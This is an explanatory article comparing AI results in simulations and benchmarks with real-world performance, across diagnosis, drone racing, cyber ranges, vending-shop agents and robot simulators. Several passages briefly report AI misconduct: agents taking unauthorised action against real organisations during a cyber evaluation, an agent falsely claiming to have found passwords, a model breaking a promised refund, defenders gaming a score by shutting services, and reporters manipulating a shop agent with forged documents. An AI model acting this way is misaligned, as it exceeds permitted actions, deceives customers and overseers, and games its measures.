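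Players could also ask the Gatekeeper for tests that the original doctors never ordered. At first it replied that the result was not available, but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a realistic result that fitted the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, some of them invented, and found eight potentially problematic but none that gave away the diagnosis. An invented result may still fit the diagnosis more neatly than a real one, since the model that wrote it had access to the diagnosis and real tests are sometimes wrong.

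Both sides used this interface, so the AI had no extra information about the patient. But the format suited the AI better, because the whole encounter took place in typed text. A language model normally works that way, while a doctor would usually see and examine the patient.

The physicians also lacked their usual support. In the 2025 version, 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience worked alone. They had to avoid search engines and all other online sources, partly because the original articles are on the internet. They averaged 20%, and the best reached 41%. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Some might have done better with fewer cases and more time.

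The Science version measured the effect of one of these restrictions. Park (2026), writing for the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web search. If the two groups were equally able, access to references narrowed a 61-point gap by 14 points, or a little under a quarter.

No one measured how the physicians would do if they could consult each other. The participants were generalists, and in a hospital a case this hard would normally go to specialists or a team. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team, since a language model has some knowledge of every specialty. The comparison of 83% with 36% may be the relevant one for a remote clinic with a single doctor, but it probably exaggerates the benefit to a large teaching hospital, by an amount the study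 can't show.

Most of the AI's advantage didn't come from Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, either. MAI-DxO is a kind of harness, and its 2025 version had one language model play five roles, including a doctor who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and another who questions expensive tests. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt, and about four points more with MAI-DxO. The newer GPT-5.5 gained more, rising from 72% to almost 87%. On the emergency cases it scored about 85% with or without the system.

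Memorised cases could have inflated the scores, just as walkthroughs helped Claude at Pokémon. To check this, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended. The AI did about as well on these as on the rest, which is good evidence against memorisation in the models they tested. The check weakens with each new model, because later training data may include the cases. However, GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 on its own, which would be surprising if it had learned the answers.

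In their 2025 paper, the researchers were cautious about applying their results to clinics. They warned that every simulated patient was ill, so they could not measure how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person. A system that always suspected something serious would lose no accuracy. They also did not know whether the gains would extend to everyday conditions. The emergency cases in the Science version partly address that, but Park describes them as coming from hospital admissions, and patients admitted to hospital are usually ill.

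In a related study, an OpenAI model did better than physicians at emergency diagnosis. David Reich, a doctor at New York's Mount Sinai Health System, commented on the study to TechSpot in *OpenAI model outperforms physicians*. He said that the technology was "possibly ready for prime time" and that the open question was how to introduce it in ways that improve care.

Google has already tested a similar system, AMIE, in a real primary care clinic, where it took the medical histories of 98 patients while physicians watched every chat. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a chat for the safety reasons set beforehand, but corrected or added to as many as six. The study had no comparison group and took place at one hospital. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) reports that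 human doctors still wrote better treatment plans. History-taking seems to have carried over well from simulation, but planning treatment in a real clinic requires information that the conversation doesn't contain, such as what the patient can afford.

Microsoft plans a larger test at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will receive normal care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This will replace the Gatekeeper with real patients, who forget or leave out details and describe symptoms vaguely. The test will also include specialists and people who turn out to have nothing serious.

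### Drone racing

In drone racing, AI's advantage in speed has held up in real flight. Human racers steer small quadcopters through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described an autonomous racing drone named Swift in the Nature paper *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots on a real course.

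Swift learned to fly in a simulator. The team then flew the real drone, recorded how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulation, and built those errors into the simulator for further training. During the races, Swift used only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer.

Swift still had some advantages over the pilots. Its motion sensors measured its acceleration and rotation directly, while a pilot had to judge both from the video. It needed about 40 milliseconds to turn what it saw into a command, and the pilots needed about 220. A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour travels four metres in those extra 180 milliseconds. But the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second. All of Swift's advantages came from equipment that works on a real drone, unlike Falco's perfect view of its opponent.

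The score was close. If two racers were equally good, a given one would win by 15–10 or better about one time in five. Swift's fastest three-lap race was half a second quicker than the best human time, which is stronger evidence of its speed. But the researchers had chosen the hardware and the course, and had used a motion-capture system in the hall to collect the data for correcting the simulator.

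Later work showed that this preparation could affect the result. *On Your Own* (2025) describes another racing drone, which beat professional pilots in an arena with equipment for measuring its exact position. In an arena without that equipment, the team could not use such measurements to fine-tune the drone, and it was competitive with a champion but did not clearly beat him.

At a drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers made most of these choices instead of the researchers. They designed the drone that both the AI teams and the human pilots flew, and gave it a single forward-facing camera. The course had 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide, in a hall 100 metres long and 30 metres wide. *MonoRace* (2026), the winning team's paper, notes that the rules banned any outside positioning system, even for fine-tuning.

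The team, from Delft University of Technology, won the time trial for AI drones and then the knockout races against humans. MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* reports that the team's drone beat three former world champions of the Drone Champions League. heise online's *Autonomous drone beats human drone world champion in race* gives the drone's top speed as 95.8 kilometres an hour. The result is better evidence about the best AI drone than about AI drones in general. A rival team that finished on the podium in several events reached only 43.2 kilometres an hour in the time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025).

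The organisers still controlled many of the conditions. The race took place indoors, without wind or rain, and the gates did not move. MRS's *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by another competing group, says that teams received training data and maps of the track in advance. Human racers also learn the course before a race, so giving teams this information was fair in a sporting contest, but a drone searching a damaged building would have no such map.

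The Delft drone also had no means of avoiding other aircraft. It still won against one human at a time, but it came third in a race between four AI drones, although it flew more than twice as fast as the slowest of them.

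## Simulations without defenders or real costs

In drone racing and StarCraft II, human opponents did their best to beat the AI. But in most tests of AI hacking, nobody tries to stop the AI, and it can fail any number of times. In many tests of whether AI can run a business, the simulated customers rarely try to trick the shop, and bad decisions lose no real money.

### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a computer network built for people or AI agents to practise attacks on. Its computers, called hosts, run ordinary software such as web servers and databases. The designers plant weaknesses, such as an out-of-date program or a reused password, and arrange them so that each break-in makes the next one possible. The agent usually starts with access to one part of the network and a goal, such as taking control of the whole network. The evaluators record how far it gets.

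The hosts run real software, so breaking into them takes real technical skill, but many ranges have no staff or software that responds to an attack. In a well-defended company, software on each computer checks for suspicious activity and sends alerts to a central system. Security staff investigate the alerts and can disconnect a computer, change stolen passwords or fix the flaw that let the intruder in, so an attacker they notice may lose weeks of work.

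Even a small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and at each one the defenders have an independent chance q of noticing the attacker and shutting it out. The chance of getting through all the steps unnoticed is

(1 − q)³².

The chance of escaping detection throughout the attack is 52% if the risk of detection at each step is 2%, 19% if it is 5%, and 3% if it is 10%. At a 5% risk per step, a model that completes 30% of its runs without defenders would complete about 6% with them. Real detection is less regular, because a company that misses the first step may miss the others for the same reason, and an attacker that expects to be watched can be more careful.

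### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 hosts in four separate sections. A full attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

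The three complete runs account for most of that lead. They contributed 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven runs averaged about 18. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since 3 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. On the other hand, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

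AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, once someone had given it access to the network. It added that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alert, so AISI "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before the equipment, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at industrial attacks.

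AISI estimated in its March 2026 paper on its ranges that The Last Ones would take a human expert 14 hours, but its publications since April have put the figure at about 20. The later estimate is the better one to use, though neither comes from timing people as they carried out the whole attack. The steps also vary greatly in length. According to the March paper, the best run at that time had completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which would have taken an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours, or less than half of the total time.

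Completion rates soon rose. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, which succeeded in 1 of 10 runs. By then, the best models were succeeding in 6 or 7 of 10 runs, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps (CAISI, 2026).

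These later runs still had no defenders, so they show that models were getting better at the same undefended task. Retrying was also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next four much harder.

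AISI recognised in April that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could not separate the best models, and it planned new ones with monitoring and real-time response. By late October 2026, its blog listed no results from such a range. The consultancy Booz Allen has published a test that included a defended network. The test gave 18 models an attacker's computer but no supporting software, and scored them partly on how far they got from first access towards full control. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos reached the end, which means the best model could get through at least one defended test network.

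How much defenders would lower the scores depends partly on how easily they can detect the models. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered the models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). But AISI's engineers later had several models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, with the same defences as the original. AISI reports that one basic commercial alerting system raised no alarm about the models' activity. Looking for weaknesses may attract less attention than a full attack, but a company with only that system would have been little better protected than an undefended range.

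### What happened when researchers added defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of defenders by running an attacking agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders were also language-model agents and could read activity logs, change firewall rules, stop programs, replace passwords and cut off hosts that the attacker had taken over.

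The team summarises the attacker's success as 41–100% without defenders and 0–55% with them. Each figure is the share of targets captured within an exercise, not the share of exercises won. The two ranges also cover different exercises. The 41% comes from eight networks on a research platform, where the attacker captured 67 of 164 hidden flags. The team added defenders to only two of those networks, and to two exercises on a commercial range.

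Comparing results on the same network gives a clearer picture. On the research platform each session lasted 60 minutes.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 hosts | Flags captured, 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender, on one host | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single host made little difference on the larger network, because the attacker could use another host with the same weakness. Against this defence, the attacker captured 60–70% of the flags, more than the 55% given in the team's summary.

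The defenders that stopped the attacker completely did so mainly by blocking network traffic before it could get established. On the 30-host network, this left every server unreachable. A company that did the same would take its own website and email offline. The scoring counted only the flags the attacker captured, so the defenders lost nothing by shutting down the services they were supposed to protect. Their perfect score on that network came largely from exploiting this gap in the scoring, much as a robot might exploit a simulator's flaws by sliding along a wall.

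The commercial exercises were larger and more realistic. In one, which modelled military intelligence networks, the attacker took all 16 hosts when there was no defender and none when there was one. In the other, a company network of about 20 hosts, a defender based on Opus 4.6 reduced the number of hosts taken by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace. A smaller model detected the attacker in a tenth of the time, but it failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker then took 11 of 13 hosts, as many as it took with no defender.

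Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report one result for each combination of network, defence and defending model on the research platform, so chance could explain small differences, such as 18 versus 21 flags, but probably not a drop from 20 flags to none in four separate sessions. The team includes staff of the company that sells the commercial exercises, which has an interest in showing that its product is still hard for AI.

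The AI defenders only partly resemble a real security team. Like real staff, they had the administrator passwords and full plans of the network. On the commercial range they started 30 minutes before the attacker, while real staff have months to fix known flaws. But real staff must pick out an intruder from employees' everyday activity, and they can't cut off a server each time something looks suspicious. The experiment shows that an active defence can change a result from near-complete success to complete failure, but not how often an ordinary company's defence would do so.

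*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that included some defences from the start. It has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and eight company-like networks with 156 hosts in total. Some networks have protective software or honeypots, which are decoy computers that reveal an intruder. The best of six AI systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more specific hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%.

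Defenders are only one possible reason why these scores look low for a model that had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. In the web tasks, the agent received only an address and had to find the vulnerable pages itself. The networks also contained many hosts with no planted flaw. Scores rose with hints, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding where to attack. The systems also set off honeypots and left warning signs, which would not have affected their results on The Last Ones. However, they sometimes got past the protective software by changing their attacks.

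### Evidence from real software

To break into a computer through its software, an attacker must find a flaw and then turn it into a working attack. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on how well Mythos Preview does both. The evidence on working attacks was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put the model seven months ahead of the earlier trend (likely between 3 and 13 months). The combined score includes AISI's ranges, so it is not fully independent of them, but several of the other benchmarks use flaws in real programs, such as the Chrome browser's engine for running web-page code.

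CAISI's tests on that engine show how much a range can differ from real software. The most capable models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, through an average of 20 of 41 real flaws. Kimi K3 did so with none, although it had once completed the range The Last Ones. That range has a path of planted weaknesses, and following it evidently requires less skill at writing new attacks than breaking into a heavily protected browser does.

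The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to software makers and other organisations to help them secure their own code. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers. But Anthropic also provided up to $100 million worth of free use, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if they had been used as heavily.

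In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The program's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier AI tools had. Experts and those tools had already checked the code many times, so it is hard to tell whether Mythos Preview missed flaws or few were left to find.

The range result therefore held up well in one respect. Mythos Preview can turn flaws in real software into working attacks, and sceptics who dismissed this as hype were wrong. But the organisations that tested it on their own code had given it access, and nobody was trying to catch it, so those tests don't show whether it could stay hidden in a company's network. The UK government's pilot of AI in cyber defence began from a similar concern. *When AI leaves the lab* warns that tests in artificial environments give "a limited understanding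 of real-world use".

Some sceptics noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public without causing a catastrophe, although it scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that other tests were too easy to show a difference between the two models. The public version of GPT-5.5 also has safeguards against misuse, which CAISI switches off when it tests US models. The lack of a catastrophe in the few months after release is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do without them.

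Real attacks provide some evidence of how AI performs outside tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations. The AI did most of the work, but only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the AI sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. People still made the main decisions, and the models were older than Mythos Preview, so the low success rate is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

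Newer agents have also acted outside their tests. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had tried to attack through the software supply chain, the code that other people's systems rely on. These incidents show that agents will use these skills on real targets, but they are too few and too unusual for estimating a success rate.

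### A simulated shop and a real one

Business simulations can leave out people who would take advantage of the AI. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, created one called Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It emails suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. The score is the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

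Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. Sonnet's results varied widely, and its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. In one failed run, the model wrongly concluded that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

The simulated customers could only buy or not buy, so they never asked for a discount, claimed the shop owed them money or requested something strange. The agent could therefore do well without being able to refuse anyone.

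Anthropic and Andon Labs tested a similar task with a real shop in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the products, set the prices and messaged customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The same model had finished Vending-Bench with an average of about $1,570, more than three times its starting money, but the real shop's value fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

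Many of the losses came from conversations. Employees talked Claudius into discount codes and free items. It offered a staff discount even though nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. It announced that it would end discounts, but was offering them again within days. It also bought metal cubes at a customer's suggestion and sold them for less than it had paid. But some mistakes had little to do with persuasion. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist.

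In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools for tracking costs and customers. The project also expanded to New York and London. Weeks in which the shop sold goods at a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to simple procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before promising anything. A second AI agent acting as Claudius's manager helped less than Anthropic had hoped, because it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

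Claudius did much worse with customers who set out to defeat it. In late 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters ran the same kind of shop in their newsroom. They persuaded Claudius to give away nearly all its stock and buy a PlayStation 5, and they used forged company documents to convince it that its manager no longer had any authority. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

Andon Labs had meanwhile made the simulation harder. Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Sonnet 4.5 turned $500 into about $3,800 in it. That fits the improvement in the second phase, but it would not have helped anyone predict what happened in the newsroom.

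The new version also lets a model make mistakes or lie without lasting consequences. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged about $8,000, then a record. In one run, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, which saved a few dollars in the simulation. A real customer might complain publicly, dispute the charge or stop coming, and a real company could face legal trouble if it did this regularly.

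The shops and the simulations are not strict paired trials, because no policy ran the same task in both settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close in the first phase, but the real Claudius had different instructions and tools, twice the starting money and a much wider choice of products. In the second phase, Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures together, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The simulated scores are averages over several runs, while each real shop ran only once.

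The real customers were unusual too. Anthropic's employees work on AI and enjoyed testing Claudius, and the reporters wanted a good story. An ordinary office would probably have fewer people trying to trick the shop, so the real results may exaggerate how badly Claudius would do there. The difference between the simulated and real balances would therefore be a poor estimate of how much the simulation overstated ability, even though the simulation showed a large profit and the first phase of the real shop lost money.

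## Testing whether simulated results hold in the real world

The Habitat study ran the same policy on the same task in simulation and in reality, a strict pairing that the vending experiments lacked. Half of its 810 runs used a robot in a real room, and the other half used a virtual copy of that room.

### The Habitat experiment

Kadian and colleagues placed tall cardboard boxes as obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room. They arranged the boxes in three layouts of increasing difficulty and scanned each layout with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes. The robot drove a loop between five marked points, and each leg counted as one run. Each policy did three loops per layout, or 45 runs in total on the robot, and the virtual robot covered the same legs from the same starting positions.

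The same program controlled both robots, and switching between them meant changing one line of code, so the software was unlikely to cause a difference in score. The nine policies differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings they had trained under. Three had trained with wall-sliding on and six with it off, and none had been run in the room before.

Wall-sliding distorted the score for path efficiency. A failed run scored 0, and a successful one scored the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the route taken. Habitat measured the route as a chain of straight lines joining the robot's positions before and after each action. Suppose a forward command pushes the virtual robot against a box, and it slides 15 centimetres along one side, rounds the corner and slides 20 centimetres along the next. It has covered 35 centimetres, but the straight line from start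 to finish runs through the box and measures only

√(15² + 20²) = 25 centimetres.

Over a whole run, the route Habitat recorded could be shorter than any route a real robot could take, so Kadian and colleagues call such paths "better than optimal".

Sliding raised eight of the nine policies' scores in the virtual room, including those of policies that had trained without it. The nine policies' path efficiency averaged 0.67 with sliding on, 0.52 with it off, and 0.57 on the real robot, so the simulator without sliding slightly understated their ability.

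The paper says that policies which learned to slide "fail disastrously" in the real world, but its own results are milder. The three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the robot, compared with 0.55 for the other six. The team also tested all nine in simulations of a large set of scanned buildings, where switching sliding off lowered the average of those three from 0.61 to 0.34, and that of the other six from 0.63 to 0.46. The three trained with sliding did depend on it more, but the real test took place in a single room with a few boxes, which may have given them little reason to slide.

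### How well the simulator predicted the robot

To measure how well simulated scores predict real ones across several policies, Kadian and colleagues proposed the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²],

where sᵢ and rᵢ are the simulated and real scores of policy i, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means that the simulated scores say almost nothing about the real ones.

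Under the settings of the 2019 Habitat competition, the SRCC for success rate was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, so the simulated rate barely distinguished them, while their real success rates varied widely. For path efficiency, the SRCC was 0.603. The nine policies form 36 pairs, and in nine of those pairs the policy that did better in simulation did worse on the robot.

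The team then looked for better simulator settings by trying sliding on and off with 11 levels of motion noise. They compared the simulated results from each of the 22 combinations with the robot results they already had. The best combination, with no sliding and no noise, raised the SRCC from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for path efficiency. It also reduced the rank reversals from nine to five.

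These improved figures are probably too high, because the team chose the settings with the same nine policies it used to report the result. Picking the best of 22 correlations favours lucky ones, just as picking the best of 20 policies does. With only nine policies, the estimate is also imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% range around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but the improvement is probably real, because the real robot stops when it touches a wall, which was a good reason to switch sliding off regardless of the search.

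The result also depended on scan quality. When the team deleted 5% of the triangles in the virtual room's surfaces, the SRCC fell by 23%.

The nine policies were the researchers' own, not competition entries, and they had adjusted the virtual robot's size and turning angle to match the real one. The study therefore shows that the competition's settings could rank policies wrongly, but not that the wrong team won.

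### Correct rankings with wrong scores

A simulator can rank policies perfectly while overstating every one of them. The following made-up success rates show how.

| Policy | Reality | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The real scores average 0.40 and Simulator 1's average 0.75. Multiplying each policy's two distances from those averages and adding the results gives

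(−0.15)(−0.20) + (−0.05)(−0.10) + (0.05)(0.10) + (0.15)(0.20) = 0.07.

The squared distances add up to 0.05 for the simulator and 0.10 for reality, so

SRCC = 0.07 / √(0.05 × 0.10) ≈ 0.99.

The same steps for Simulator 2 give 0.09 / √(0.10 × 0.10) = 0.90.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which the developers of the robot simulator SIMPLER introduced in 2024, measures how costly the ranking mistakes are. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the gap between their real scores, and otherwise it is zero. MMRV takes the largest violation involving each policy and averages these over all the policies:

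MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ,

where n is the number of policies and vᵢⱼ is the violation for policies i and j. Lower is better. Simulator 1 makes no mistakes, so its MMRV is 0. Simulator 2 reverses C and D, whose real scores differ by 0.10, so its MMRV is

(0 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.05.

Simulator 1 is better on both SRCC and MMRV, but it overstates every policy's success rate by 0.30 or 0.40, while Simulator 2 overstates them by only 0.05 on average. A developer who wants to know which policy to install should use Simulator 1, because Simulator 2 would lead them to pick C instead of D. But someone who needs to know whether D succeeds often enough to be safe would be badly misled by Simulator 1's score of 0.90. Neither SRCC nor MMRV can reveal this problem, because adding the same amount to every simulated score, or halving them all, doesn't change either measure.

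Many studies also report Spearman's correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. It is 1 for Simulator 1 and 0.8 for Simulator 2. Unlike MMRV, it doesn't depend on how much the misplaced policies differ in real-world performance.

### Contests with a physical stage

Some robot competitions test entrants in simulation first and then on real machines. In the BARN Challenge, a wheeled robot must cross a course crowded with obstacles as fast as possible without touching any. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022), the organisers' report on the first contest, says that five teams entered the simulated qualifier and three went on to the physical courses. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2023) report ten entrants and six finalists in the second contest. According to the organisers' 2024 report, the top four teams in simulation advanced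 to three physical courses.

The organisers concluded in 2022 that the task was "far from being a solved problem", even though it looks simple to experienced roboticists. A year later they saw progress towards systems that work in many courses without adjustment.

This format can show when the simulator overstates a robot's ability but not when it understates it, because a robot that does badly in the simulator never reaches the real course, even if it would have done well there. The finalists are also too few to judge the simulator by. With three finalists, the physical ranking would match the simulated one by chance one time in six.

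The RealAIGym contests use a much simpler machine, a double pendulum made of two rods joined end to end. The controller must swing both rods upright and balance them using a motor at only one of the two joints. *AI Olympics challenge with Evolutionary Soft Actor Critic* (2024), an entrant's paper, describes a simulated stage that runs for ten seconds at 500 steps per second and includes robustness tests. The hardware stage then uses a physical pendulum. A photograph in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (2025) shows someone disturbing it with a stick at the 2024 contest. The pendulum's design and software are open, so other groups can build one and repeat the comparison. But the pendulum has only two joints and doesn't pick anything up, so it avoids most of the contact problems that make robot hands hard to simulate.

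*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms with 42 simulated and 18 real tasks, allows a fuller comparison. Its entrants, called policies, are mostly vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Liu, Shen and colleagues analysed videos of the benchmark's runs with a tool called PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5 (*A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, 2026). Nine policies appeared on both the simulated and real leaderboards.

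| Policy | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Rank in simulation | Rank in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.7% | 17.1% | 1 | 1 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2= | 4= |
| X-VLA | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2= | 4= |
| StarVLA-α | 4.2% | 1.8% | 4 | 6= |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5 | 3 |
| π0 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 6 | 6= |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 7= | 8 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.1% | 4.7% | 7= | 2 |
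| Spirit v1.5 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 9 | 9 |

The simulator ranked the best and worst policies correctly but misplaced InternVLA-A1 badly. The Spearman correlation between the simulated and real-world success rankings was about 0.58. When Liu, Shen and colleagues instead ranked the policies by how far they got through a task, as scored by an AI model from the videos, the correlation fell to 0.18.

On the six tasks similar enough to compare directly, all nine policies made less progress in reality than in simulation. The gap between the two success columns doesn't measure the overstatement, because the full task lists differ, and π0.5 did better on the real list.

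Chance also makes the real-world ranking less reliable. The published percentages correspond to 8 successes in 170 runs for InternVLA-A1 and 3 in 170 for π0. A few lucky grasps could account for the difference between InternVLA-A1's second place and π0's tie for sixth.

### Why recent studies disagree

Other studies report almost perfect agreement between simulated and real results. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies in a video world model. They started each simulated run from the first images of a real test on RoboArena, a public leaderboard for robot arms, and let the policy act inside the generated video for 30 seconds. The language model GPT-4o scored each video from 0 to 5. Across eight policies and 4,186 runs, the Pearson correlation with the real leaderboard was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation was 0.970.

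Part of the difference between 0.989 and 0.18 could come from the choice of policies. Suppose each simulated score is the real score plus an independent error. If the real scores have a standard deviation of τ and the errors one of σ, the expected correlation is roughly

τ / √(τ² + σ²).

A simulator is much better at separating a good robot policy from a hopeless one than at separating two similar ones. If the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and the policies' real scores have a standard deviation of 20, the correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.97. If the real scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same simulator gives a correlation of 0.37.

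In RoboDojo, eight of the nine policies succeeded in fewer than 5% of real runs, and π0.5 did far better. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates is 0.71 with π0.5 and 0.19 without it, so the higher figure mostly reflects π0.5 outperforming the other policies in both settings.

Some high correlations are calculated from very few policies. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a video of a scene into a physics simulation of it. Over seven tasks, the average Pearson correlation was 0.911 and the average MMRV was 0.018. But three of the seven tasks involved only three policies each. With three policies, a simulator whose results were unrelated to real performance would produce a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also compares three policies, with five real runs of each policy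 per task. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation from four policies and 20 real runs per configuration.

A high correlation may not be based on how policies perform in the real world. *BWM* (2026) lists correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 between six video simulators' scores and "true" scores, which come from another simulator.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, report 0.86 for their strongest policy, using Google's Veo video model as the simulator. That figure comes from comparing one policy's performance under different conditions, such as a new tablecloth, a distracting toy or an unfamiliar object. The simulator could therefore predict which changes would hurt the policy most. In a separate test, the team compared eight versions of its robot policy on 80 combinations of scene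 and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated every version's real success rate.

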